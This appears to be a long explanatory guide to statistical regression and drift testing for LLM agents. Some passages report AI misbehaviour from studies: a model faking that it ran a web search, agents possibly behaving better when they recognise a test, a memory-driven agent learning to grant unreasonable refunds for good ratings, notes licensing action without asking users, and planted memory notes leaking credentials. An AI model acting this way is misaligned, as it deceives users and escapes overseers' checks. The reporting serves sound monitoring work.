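Fixed-size tests waste runs when the answer is obvious early. The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test, that lets the analyst check after every run without inflating the error rates. Bhardwaj adapts it to agents. To decide whether the refund agent still succeeds 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%, the shop would do the following:

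1. Start a running score at 0.
2. After each success, add ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.118. After each failure, add ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.693.
3. If the score falls to ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25, stop and conclude that the rate is still 90%.
4. If the score rises to ln(0.90/0.05) = +2.89, stop and conclude that it has fallen to 80%.
5. Otherwise, do another run.

These limits allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the fall. The test ends early if the first 20 runs all succeed or the first five all fail. It takes about 54 runs on average whether the true rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test against the same baseline. Bhardwaj's worked example gives averages of 52 and 34, but his formulas produce about 54 for both. If the true rate is 85%, between the two hypotheses, the average rises to about 80, and some tests run much longer. The method also treats the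 90% baseline as known, so an error in that figure affects the result.

Wald's guarantee holds only if the shop follows the stopping rule, but other tests remain valid whenever the shop chooses to stop. They can be understood as a series of fair bets. Suppose the shop starts with an imaginary dollar and bets against the claim that its agent still succeeds 90% of the time. Each success multiplies the money by 0.80/0.90 = 0.89, and each failure doubles it. If the claim is true, the average multiplier is 0.9 × 0.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 1, so the shop can't expect to gain. The probability that its money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check after every run for a year and raise an alarm at $20, with a total false-alarm risk of at most 5%.

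If the rate is 80% from the start, the alarm takes about 70 runs on average to go off. But if the agent first works normally for 200 runs, the dollar will typically have shrunk to less than a tenth of a cent, and detecting the same fall takes about 230 more runs. Continuous monitoring therefore often uses control charts, which stop old good results from masking a recent decline.

The shop can also use the betting method to compare two versions on the same tasks. It looks only at tasks where one version succeeded and the other failed. If nothing has changed, each version is equally likely to be the one that failed, so the shop can bet on those results as it would on a fair coin.

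### When trivial changes are significant

When an agent is busy, a test can detect changes that the agent didn't cause. At 100,000 refunds a month, a test at the 5% level will usually detect a change of 0.4 percentage points, but customers' habits or parcel delays could move the rate by that much in any month.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The shop first states its minimum effect of interest, say one point, as a margin. It then asks whether the data rule out any change larger than that. In practice, it calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that the whole interval lies between −1 and +1. (The interval is 90% because the method consists of two one-sided tests, each at 5%.)

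Suppose the success rate falls from 90.0% to 89.7%, with 100,000 refunds in each month. The fall is statistically significant, and its 90% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.52 percentage points. The whole interval is inside the margin, so the shop can conclude the fall is probably real but too small to act on.

Bhardwaj's verdict rule handles this case badly. It returns "inconclusive" because the drop is significant, which rules out a "pass", but below the minimum effect, which rules out a "fail". The 200,000 refunds are enough to show that the drop is below the minimum effect, so an equivalence test would justify a "pass".

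Equivalence tests can also show when evidence of stability is weak. If the agent succeeds in 45 of 50 runs both before and after an update, the observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +10 points. To show that a 90% success rate has stayed within five points, the shop would need about 620 runs of each version, or about 15,400 for a margin of one point. Showing that nothing important has changed will often take more runs than detecting a large fall.

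### AgentAssay

*AgentAssay*, a March 2026 technical report by the independent researcher Bhardwaj, combines several of these methods in open-source software. Its main claims are that the software needs 78% fewer runs and has an 86% detection rate where ordinary pass-or-fail testing detects nothing.

Bhardwaj estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5–15, so checking one new version with about 100 runs for each of 50 test scenarios would cost $25,000–75,000. The 100 runs are meant to detect a ten-point drop in success rate, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 10% chance of missing the drop. That number matches a one-sided test in which the old success rate is already known to be 90%, which needs about 101 runs. The general formula Bhardwaj cites for the number gives about 190. If the team measures both versions, his formula for comparing them gives about 214 runs of each.

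The verdict rule also limits detection, because a "fail" requires the observed drop to be at least as large as the minimum effect. If the minimum is ten points and the true drop is exactly ten points, the observed drop will fall below ten about half the time by chance. The detection rate for such a drop therefore stays near 50% however many runs are added, below the 90% that Bhardwaj claims. A team that wants to catch ten-point drops could set the minimum at five points instead.

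The most ambitious part of the framework is the behavioural fingerprint. The software reduces each trace to 14 numbers that describe things like the share of calls to each tool, the number of steps, the length of the answer, errors and recoveries, and cost. It then compares the average fingerprint of two versions with Hotelling's T² test, which extends the usual comparison of two averages to many measures at once:

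T² = [n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × dᵀ S⁻¹ d

Here, d is the list of differences between the two versions' averages, and S is a table of how much each measure varies and how the measures vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of S gives more weight to differences that go against how the measures usually vary together. For example, suppose runs with more tool calls nearly always cost more, with a correlation of 0.9. Over 50 runs of each version, the new version averages 0.3 standard deviations more calls but costs 0.3 standard deviations less. Neither difference is significant by itself, but T² is 45, far above its 5% limit of about 6.2, because more calls at a lower cost is very unusual for this agent.

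The test could detect changes that leave the success rate unchanged, such as an agent dropping a tool call. But it cannot show whether a change is harmful, and fingerprints made of totals and shares miss changes that affect only the order of the steps.

Bhardwaj's experiments covered five models and three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and writing code), with 7,605 runs in all. Of these, 5,250 described how the models normally vary. The rest supported a comparison of five testing methods on ten combinations of model and scenario, with 25 repetitions of each:

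| Method | Average runs per check | Reported detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed size, pass or fail | 100 | 0% |
| Sequential, pass or fail | 22 | 0% |
| Sequential with fingerprints | 20.3 | 86% |
| The same, with run numbers adapted to the agent's variability | 20.3 | 86% |
| Full system, using stored traces | 0 | 94% |

The experiments don't support the headline claims. Every agent passed every run, so pass-or-fail testing had no drop to detect, and its 0% detection rate was correct. The 78% saving also results from every run passing. When all runs succeed, the sequential score falls by the same amount each time and reaches its limit after the same number of runs, which is why the average of 22 runs has zero spread. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the expected saving against a fixed test is closer to half.

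The 86% is harder to interpret because Bhardwaj does not report introducing any known fault into the agents, so a detection can't be told apart from a false alarm. Bhardwaj says that such experiments are still in preparation. If the agents were in fact unchanged, the test raised false alarms 86% of the time instead of the intended 5%. An A/A comparison, which tests an unchanged agent against itself, would have settled this. Bhardwaj also reports inconsistent results for the same method, 79% in one place and 86% in another.

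The full system's 94% is reported with zero new runs, but Bhardwaj also proves that testing a new version requires fresh runs of it. Stored traces can only supply data on the old version. The 25 repetitions probably share some runs too, because 250 fixed-size checks of 100 separate runs each would need 25,000 runs, more than three times the study's total.

The tasks were also small. Runs averaged 106 to 561 tokens, depending on the model, and cost a third of a cent or less, far below the $5–15 runs that motivate the work. Bhardwaj acknowledges that he did not test agents that take hundreds of steps, and that the statistics assume independent runs of a model that stays the same throughout the test. The framework is a useful collection of methods, but there is no evidence yet of how often it detects a real change.

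### Choosing a smaller set of tasks

A company can also cut costs by running fewer tasks. The developers of OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, already offer tests on random samples of 50 or 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose tasks for coding agents so that the sample's success rate stays close to that of the full set after an update.

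Their best method first groups the tasks by how many times earlier versions solved them. It then removes words such as "passed" from the old traces and converts each trace into a list of numbers, so that similar traces get similar lists. Within each group, it picks the tasks whose traces are closest to the group's average.

The researchers tested this on 31,779 traces from 58 past benchmark runs, always choosing tasks from earlier runs and checking the result on later ones. When the later runs used a different model or different settings, samples of 25 tasks out of 250 gave these errors, in percentage points:

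| How the 25 tasks were chosen | Typical error | Largest error, typical sample | Largest error, unlucky sample (1 in 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.3 | 13.8 | 22.4 |
| At random within groups of similar difficulty | 5.0 | 9.6 | 15.9 |
| Closest to each group's average trace | 4.3 | 8.6 | 8.6 |

Most of the reduction in typical error comes from grouping tasks by past results, which doesn't require analysing traces. Using traces to choose tasks within those groups mainly helps avoid unrepresentative samples. In one case, where the success rate on the full set was 43%, 12 tasks drawn at random within the groups had a rate of 100%, while the trace-based choice gave 42%. Sampling 10% of the tasks also cut token use by about 90%, from 3.44 billion for six full benchmark runs to 345 million.

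Ayyad and colleagues measured how well a sample estimates the overall success rate, not how well it detects a change. If a sample overestimates that rate by four points both before and after an update, the errors cancel when the two versions are compared, but random variation between runs does not. With Devstral-2's within-task variance, running each version once on the same 25 tasks would reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more. With the 50-task OpenHands sample, the threshold would be about 14 points.

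By running the 25 tasks ten times each, the team could detect a change as small as about six points on those tasks. But running all 250 tasks once takes the same number of runs and can detect a change of the same size if it is spread evenly across the tasks. It also includes the unusual tasks that a method based on average traces tends to leave out, so a fault that affects only gift orders would show up.

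## How can live traffic be compared from week to week?

Suppose the refund agent succeeds on 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. If hard requests rise from 20% to 40% of traffic after Christmas, overall success falls from 88% to 81%, although the agent hasn't changed. This is the same false drop as in the earlier disputed-returns example, and it will usually be statistically significant with a few hundred requests from each week.

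The shop can remove the effect by reweighting. It measures this week's success rate on each type of request, then averages those rates using the baseline's shares:

adjusted rate = sum over types of (baseline share × this week's success rate)

The result is 88% again. Reweighting also helps when the agent and the traffic change together. If success on easy requests drops to 93% in the same week, the raw rate is 79.8% and the adjusted rate is 86.4%. The change in the agent accounts for 1.6 points of the 8.2-point fall, and the new mix accounts for the other 6.6.

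### Where reweighting fails

A new type of request has no baseline, so if the shop launches a subscription at New Year and 10% of January's requests concern it, the shop can compare only the other 90%. Types that are rare this week cause a milder problem. If gift orders made up a fifth of the baseline but only ten arrive this week, chance variation in those ten results alone gives the adjusted rate a standard deviation of about three percentage points.

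The labels can also shift, because a shop with thousands of requests will probably use a language model to sort them, and that model can change. Suppose an update makes it label a quarter of the hard requests as easy, while the agent and the traffic stay the same. The "easy" group now contains some hard requests, so its success rate falls from 95% to 92.9%. The adjusted rate falls to 86.4%, the same figure that a real decline produced above, although the raw rate is still 88%. The shop can avoid this by relabelling both periods with one version of the model.

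Labels should describe the request as it arrived, because a label such as "took more than ten steps" depends partly on the agent. If the agent gets worse, easy requests take more steps and move into the hard group, which hides some of the decline.

Customers also adapt to the agent. If it keeps asking for photographs, people start attaching them, which turns hard claims into easy ones. Others give up and phone the shop, so their requests disappear from the traces. Because the agent itself has caused these changes in traffic, reweighting may remove part of the effect that the shop wants to measure.

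### Four ways to make the comparison

| Design | What it holds constant | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live traffic before and after a date | Only the request types that the shop reweights | Results have changed | Season, customers, tools and agent can all change together |
| Probe set on a schedule | The tasks | The agent's results on those tasks have changed | The tasks become stale or were never typical |
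| Replay of recorded requests through old and new versions | The requests | The versions respond differently to past requests | Tools and customers cannot respond as they would have |
| Random assignment of live requests at the same time | On average, everything except the version | The version caused the difference | Both versions must be running |

Rates of misbehaviour in live traffic can change a lot during a single release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving users about tool use, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The conversations came from four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The median variation within a release was larger than the median change from one release to the next, although the biggest changes occurred between releases.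 OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods, so not all of the variation came from users. Still, a company that compares the weeks before and after an update could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

Random assignment avoids this. The shop randomly sends some customers to the old version and others to the new one during the same weeks. A courier strike or a slow payment service then affects both groups alike, so a difference between them that is too large to be chance must come from the version. No other design removes such calendar effects from results with live customers. The shop should keep each customer on one version, because one person's messages are related. It should also give each version its own memory, so that one version's notes don't influence the other.

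This works only while the shop can still run the old version, which it can do after editing its own prompt but not after a provider replaces the model without notice.

With a probe set, the shop can compare the agent's new results with old ones without running the old version again. But the tasks go out of date. If the shop shortens its returns window from 30 days to 14, the correct answer to a probe about a kettle delivered 20 days ago changes, and an agent that applies the new rule will appear to have got worse. When the shop replaces old tasks, it can keep results comparable by running the old and new sets side by side for a few weeks.

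Probe tasks may also look artificial. Williams and colleagues gave a model complete records and asked whether each came from a test or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of records from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. An agent that can tell the difference may behave better on the probe set than with customers.

Old tasks can still be informative. Williams and colleagues also tried to predict misbehaviour rates using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT conversations. The two sources also had different users, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the age of the conversations.

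### Why replay breaks when tools act on the world

In the simplest form of replay, the new version receives a recorded conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. Williams and colleagues used this method to predict how releases would behave. When the live rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. However, their forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

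Their worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the live rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they replayed GPT-5.4's conversations through GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched the live ones, so any gap had to come from the replay system. Without such gaps, the largest error for any category would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Any company that uses replay can run the same check by replaying the old version's conversations through the old version.

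Tools make replay much harder. Suppose the shop replays the cracked-kettle request a month later, after the customer has received her $48:

- If the new version calls the real `look_up_order`, it finds that the shop has already paid and correctly refuses. The comparison counts this as a failure.
- If the shop supplies the recorded tool results instead, the replay works until the new version makes a call that the old one did not, such as a request for a photograph. The record contains no answer.
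- If the new version can use the real `process_refund`, it may pay the customer twice.

Even repeating the same actions may not recreate the same situation. *AndroidFlux* (2026) describes 80 cases in which a phone agent made an error. In 15 of them, replaying the recorded actions did not lead back to the error. One reason was that phones list apps by recent use, so an app's position depended on earlier tasks. The researchers had to rebuild those 15 situations by hand and save each as a snapshot, a complete copy of the phone's state.

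*Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes software that takes snapshots automatically in a simulated environment. Before each user reply, the software saves the conversation, the agent's memory and the state of the tools, so a later test can continue from that point. The refund shop could do this with its own database, but not with its payment company's.

Another option is to have a language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitator could see the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool results, and it had read-only access to network services. A second model, shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the imitator lacked these aids, the figure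 was 11.6%. A realistic tool result can still be wrong, but GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in simulated sessions were also similar to those in real sessions.

### Building tests from deployment traces

Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, published in September, avoid running tools altogether. Their system, developed at ByteDance, turns problems found in live traffic into tests:

1. A developer describes an unwanted behaviour, such as retrying a failed job without reading its error log.
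2. A program searches the traces for signs of it, such as particular errors or sequences of calls. A cheap language model then checks each match.
3. The system cuts each confirmed trace just before the agent's mistake.
4. The model under test receives everything up to that point and writes one turn, which may include tool calls. The system does not carry them out.
5. Three language models grade the turn from 0 to 5, and an average of at least 4 is a pass.

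The system built 107 tests containing 4,125 decision points from 252,557 sessions with coding and general-purpose agents, collected over six weeks. Two human reviewers both confirmed the unwanted behaviour in 84 of 100 sampled cases. Nine recent models passed 26.7% of the time on average. They passed 67.9% of the time when they only had to produce a valid tool call, but 8.1% when they had to run a check before proceeding, as the refund agent does with `verify_identity`.

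These pass rates do not measure how often the models misbehave in live use, because each test starts from a point where an agent has already gone wrong. In 57.0% of the failures, the response avoided repeating the original mistake but fell short of the grading criteria in some other way. Each test also ends after one turn, so it cannot show whether the agent would have corrected itself.

Min and colleagues suggest using the tests to compare successive versions of a model, but have not tried it. A company that does so should rerun the old version on the tests instead of relying on its recorded mistakes. Suppose the refund agent randomly skips the identity check in one run out of 300, and the shop builds a test from the runs where it did. The recorded pass rate is zero because the system selects only failures, but the same agent would pass nearly every case on a second attempt, so it would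 appear to have solved the problem even though it had not changed.

### Catching a slow decline

When an agent gets worse gradually, no single week may look unusual. A cumulative-sum control chart, a method from factory quality control, adds up small shortfalls until together they are too large to ignore. To detect a fall in the success rate, the shop calculates:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + (baseline − xₜ) − k)

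Here xₜ is this week's score and Cₜ is the running total, which starts at 0. The allowance k stops ordinary variation from building up, and is usually half the fall the shop wants to catch. The shop raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit, h. This is close to Wald's sequential test from the previous section, except that the total never falls below zero, so a long run of good weeks cannot hide a later decline.

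Suppose the baseline is 88% and the shop grades about 1,000 refunds a week, which gives the weekly score a standard deviation of about one point. To catch a one-point fall, it sets k to 0.5 and h to 4. Each week, it adds 87.5 minus the score. With ten invented scores, the chart runs as follows:

| Week | Adjusted success rate (%) | 87.5 − score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
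| 2 | 87.3 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 88.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.1 | +0.4 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 88.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 86.7 | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 87.2 | +0.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 86.2 | +1.3 | 2.4 |
| 9 | 86.5 | +1.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 86.1 | +1.4 | 4.8 (alarm) |

The lowest score, 86.1%, is 1.9 standard deviations below the baseline, so testing each week separately at the 5% level would not have flagged a change.

A lower limit catches declines sooner but produces more false alarms. With k at 0.5, the averages are:

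| Limit h | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a one-point fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 weeks | 6.4 weeks |
| 4 | 336 weeks | 8.4 weeks |
| 5 | 930 weeks | 10.4 weeks |

A rule that is applied to each week separately, with a false alarm every 336 weeks, would take about 25 weeks to detect the same fall. The chart detects larger falls faster, and at a limit of 4 it detects a two-point fall in about 3.3 weeks. But a team running 20 such charts should expect a false alarm about every 17 weeks.

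These averages depend on an accurate baseline. If the true rate is 87.5% instead of 88%, the chart with a limit of 4 raises an alarm about every 27 weeks even though nothing has changed. A baseline from four ordinary weeks has a standard error of half a point, so errors of that size are common. The shop also needs to enter adjusted rates on the chart and measure how much ordinary weeks vary, because holidays and slow suppliers add variation that a formula based on sample size leaves out.

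After an alarm, the shop needs to know when the decline began. Change-point detection tries every way to split the past scores into an earlier and a later period. For each split, it calculates how much better two separate averages fit the scores than a single average does. In the example, the best split comes after week 5, with averages of 88.0% before it and 86.5% after it.

That gives the shop a place to start looking in its log of changes, but the date is uncertain. A division after week 3 fits almost as well, and the invented decline is gradual, so it has no exact starting date. The method also chooses the best of nine divisions, which makes it more likely to find a large gap by chance. The p-value for the best division is 2.3%, above the 0.56% threshold set by the Bonferroni correction. The control chart could raise an alarm with the same data because it also used the 88% baseline from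 earlier weeks.

Either method can track measures other than success. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) proposes one that doesn't require grading the results. It estimates how much a message helps predict the other side's next message, beyond what can be predicted from that side's own previous message. When the researchers replaced messages with others from the same conversation, the measure fell by about 90%, so it does respond to broken connections between messages. But they did not test it on a system that had drifted, and they report no alarm limit, false-alarm rate or detection delay.

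### Agents that change as they remember

If the shop empties its agent's memory before each monthly test, it tests the agent as it was on launch day, while its customers are dealing with an agent that has months of notes.

The shop can measure the effect by saving a copy of the memory every month. It then runs the same probe set on the same day with an empty memory, an old copy and the current one. It restores the memory before each run so that notes from one test don't carry over to the next. Because the model and the tasks are the same, any difference beyond chance comes from the memory.

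Memory often helps agents improve with experience. *PSPA-Bench* (2026) tested phone agents before and after they gained experience with a user's tasks. Agents with persistent memory improved consistently, while those without it improved little or got worse.

The benefit may not last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, let a coding agent manage its own notes while it worked through a long series of visual puzzles. There was no attacker, and each model stayed fixed:

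| Model | Accuracy without memory | Peak with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Some decline from the peak is to be expected, because the peak is the best of several noisy scores. Firmer evidence comes from a repeated experiment, in which GPT-5.4's average accuracy over ten runs on 33 puzzles fell from 55.1% after one pass of updating its notes to 38.5% after ten. The way the agent rewrote its notes seems to have caused the drop. Summarising the same experience all at once worked better than updating the summary repeatedly, and just keeping the original records worked about as well as the summarising methods that Zhang and colleagues tested.

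Memory can also make an agent less safe. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a coding agent built up notes from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The agent's refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before it had the notes to 54.4% with them. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9%.

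Changes of this kind can be sudden. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. Shortly before the collapse, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to associate refunds with good ratings. Each test used only ten requests, so this is one example, not an estimate of how often such collapses happen. A shop that saves its agent's memory could look for a similar association among the entries added since the last good test.

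Checking the agent's notes might catch a problem before it affects customers. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) simulated everyday 24-turn conversations with a personal assistant and examined what it wrote to its memory. All four models they tested wrote some notes that made it more acceptable to act without asking the user first. The researchers scored the notes, not the agent's later actions, so the study shows a risk of changed behaviour but does not measure the change. They also built a checker that reviews each edit to memory. In its most careful setting, it missed 4–5% of risky edits but rejected 49–61% of harmless ones, so the shop's staff would have many false alarms to review.

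To find out which note in an agent's memory is responsible, a company can replay a run from a saved state with one note altered. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses this method against harmful notes, mainly ones planted by attackers, so its results do not show how ordinary use changes an agent. In one example, an airline-booking agent retrieves five notes, and one that looks routine makes it send payments to an attacker's address. Only altering that note stops the customer's credentials from leaking. Each note needs its own replay, which is too slow while a customer waits but feasible in a later investigation.

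Tests with the current memory and with no memory can still miss a difference between two versions. *ReplayLens* (2026) describes an agent whose records show a score of 0.9 for strategy A and 0.1 for strategy B. The agent may choose A because of the score, because it prefers the name "A", or because that record comes first. The researchers also compared pairs of methods for writing memories. In five pairs, the two methods led to identical decisions with the original records and with no memory, but to different decisions when the researchers rearranged the records. If an update changes how the refund agent uses its notes, the shop might therefore see no difference until new notes arrive in a different order.

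## How can the way an agent works be compared, not only its results?

Two agents can solve nearly the same share of tasks in different ways. In *What Resolve Rate Hides*, Shu, Chong and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In the OpenCode harness, the models GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 71.6% and 71.4% of the tasks. But the median run took 33 steps with GLM-5 and 17 with Opus 4.6, and 8.3% of GLM-5's actions failed, compared with 4.4% of Opus 4.6's. If a company replaced Opus 4.6 with GLM-5, its success rate would barely change, but its agent would take nearly twice as many steps.

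### Turning a trace into data

To compare how agents work, software first reduces each trace to a row of measures. The refund for the cracked kettle would give this row:

| Measure | How the software calculates it | Kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool shares | Calls to each tool, divided by all calls | 20% for each of five tools |
| Order | Pairs of consecutive calls | Look up → verify, verify → policy, policy → refund, refund → confirm |
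| Retries | Repeats of a call that has just failed | 0 |
| Tokens | Total over all model calls | 2,400 (an invented figure) |
| Escalations | Transfers to a member of staff | 0 |
| Unchecked actions | Refunds with no successful identity check before them | 0 of 1 |

For a coding agent, a measure like the last one is the share of its edits that change files it had not read earlier in the run.

The way a dashboard measures tool use affects which changes it shows. Suppose an update makes the refund agent look up every order twice. It still calls each of the other four tools once per run, but each one's share of calls falls from 20% to 17% because a run now contains six calls instead of five. A chart of shares would show all five tools changing, while a chart of calls per run would show a change only in the order lookup tool.

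Counting errors in an agent's raw logs can overstate how often its tools fail. A text search that finds nothing can return a failure code, as a crash does, and a coding agent may confirm a bug by running a test it expects to fail. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories*, separated such cases from genuine tool failures and found far fewer errors than appeared in the raw logs.

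Software can also miss events in an agent's run. Shu and colleagues' program found a test command near the end of about 38% of runs, but it found a passing test anywhere in the run for only 1.4–4.4% of tasks, depending on the model and harness. The agents solved 64–78% of the tasks, so the program probably overlooked many passing tests. If a harness update changed the format of test results, a measure like this could jump even if the agent worked as before.

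### How far apart are two sets of tool calls?

The population stability index (PSI) comes from credit scoring, where banks use it to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones. It compares two sets of shares:

PSI = sum over categories of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

Here p is a category's share in the baseline and q is its share now. Suppose the shop sorts its agent's tool calls into three kinds:

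| Kind of call | Baseline share | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ups | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Messages to customers | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
| Transfers to staff | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.12 |

By custom, analysts treat an index below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change, and anything higher as a large one. These limits are conventions and do not correspond to a fixed rate of false alarms. If the agent hasn't changed, and the tool calls are independent, the index behaves roughly like this:

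PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²

Here n and m are the numbers of calls in the two periods, and χ² is a random quantity whose average is the number of categories minus one. Chance therefore produces a higher index when there are more categories or fewer calls. The probability that an unchanged agent exceeds 0.1 is:

| Calls in each period | Three kinds of call | Twenty kinds of call |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8% | Over 99% |
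| 200 | 0.7% | 95% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 0.01% |

So an agent with 20 tools would trigger the alarm nearly every week if the shop compared 200 calls from each week. In the three-category example, chance alone would produce an index of 0.12 or more about 22% of the time with 50 calls in each period, but almost never with 1,000.

Tool calls in the same run are not independent, so the index is noisier than this table suggests. The shop can get a better limit by pooling the runs from both periods, dividing them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculating the index. After repeating this several thousand times, it sets the limit at the value that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. It has to shuffle whole runs to keep dependent calls together. Shuffling doesn't account for differences between weeks, such as server load, so an A/A comparison spread over several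 days remains useful.

The index also can't be calculated when a tool appears for the first time, because p is then zero and the formula divides by it. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but the result depends on which number they choose. If a new tool receives 1% of calls, replacing the zero with 0.01% adds 0.046 to the index, while replacing it with 0.0001% adds 0.092.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this problem by comparing each set of shares with the average of the two, r = (p + q)/2:

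JSD = ½ × sum of p × log₂(p / r) + ½ × sum of q × log₂(q / r)

A category with a share of zero adds nothing to this measure's sum. The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they have no category in common, and in the example above it is 0.021. It has no natural alarm level either, so the shop would set one by shuffling.

### Lengths, costs and texts

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can compare numerical measures, such as token use and duration, between two periods. For every possible value, it finds the share of runs at or below that value in each period. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 70% of runs used at most 2,000 tokens before an update and 55% do so afterwards, and the gap is smaller at all other values, the statistic is 0.15. This is significant at the 5% level with 200 runs in each period, where the threshold is about 0.136, but not with 100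 runs in each, where the threshold is about 0.19.

The test can detect many kinds of change in the middle of the range, but it is weak at detecting changes in rare, extreme runs. Suppose 1% of runs get stuck in a loop and cost 50 times as much as a normal run. If that share rises to 3%, the average cost per run goes up by about two-thirds, yet the largest gap is only 0.02. A team that pays by the token should also track the average cost and the most expensive runs.

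To compare texts, such as the agent's messages to customers, software first uses a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Maximum mean discrepancy then compares two collections of embeddings:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here k measures how similar two texts are, a and a′ are two texts from the first period, and b and b′ are two from the second. If the average similarity is 0.80 within each period and 0.74 between periods, the result is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.12. If nothing has changed, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero.

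This method can find changes that a comparison of averages misses. Suppose the agent used to write in a neutral tone, and now half of its messages are warm and half are curt. The average embedding might barely move, but messages from the new period would be less similar to one another. With a suitable choice of k, the discrepancy is zero only if the two distributions of embeddings are identical. But the method depends on what the embeddings capture. "I have refunded your order" and "I have not refunded your order" differ by one word and may get similar embeddings.

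A company can apply the same methods to the reasoning a model writes before it acts, if the provider makes that text available. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a lending agent that still approves 73% of applications but now for different reasons, a change that monitoring only its decisions would miss. The paper proposes measuring the angle between the average embedding of reasoning from approved test runs and the average from recent runs.

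Their simulation shows that such a monitor can raise frequent false alarms if its alarm level is set using the wrong sample sizes. They compared 500 baseline samples with 100 recent ones. When the alarm level was set by repeatedly splitting the baseline into two halves of 250 and measuring the distance between them, unchanged agents exceeded it about 90% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The level was too low because the noise in these distances is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the halves, but 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the real comparison. Setting the level with samples of 500 and 100 drawn from the baseline fixed the problem. All of the embeddings were artificial, and the changes that the researchers introduced were large, so the study provides little evidence of how well the monitor would detect a real change.

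A model's written reasoning also does not always show what caused its action. Narayanan and Nagaraj cite research in which details of a prompt influenced a model's answers without appearing in its explanations. The refund agent might write that it is following the returns policy when the customer's angry tone actually changed its decision. If the stated reasoning changes, that is a good reason to look more closely at the agent's actions, but unchanged reasoning is weak evidence that the agent still decides in the same way.

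### Aligning runs and naming patterns

Tool shares contain no information about order. If an update makes the refund agent check the customer's identity after it has paid instead of before, every share stays the same. An alignment would reveal the change:

- Before: look up order, verify identity, fetch policy, refund, confirm
- After: look up order, fetch policy, refund, verify identity, confirm

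The longest sequence that both runs contain in the same order has four steps: look up, fetch policy, refund and confirm. The runs differ in the identity check, which is not part of that sequence.

Shu and colleagues built TraceProbe, a program that compares how coding agents work. It first sorts each step into one of nine types, such as reading a file, searching or running a command, and records the step's result. Its Converge component then aligns two runs, matching steps only if they have the same type, a compatible target (such as the same file) and a compatible result. Finally, it groups the unmatched steps and classifies the differences between the runs.

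TraceProbe was applied to 2,500 runs from five combinations of model and harness. When a failed run was aligned with a successful run on the same task, the failed run typically first went to a different function in the code about 20 steps before it ended. That step gives an engineer a place to start reading, but it doesn't prove that the different function caused the failure.

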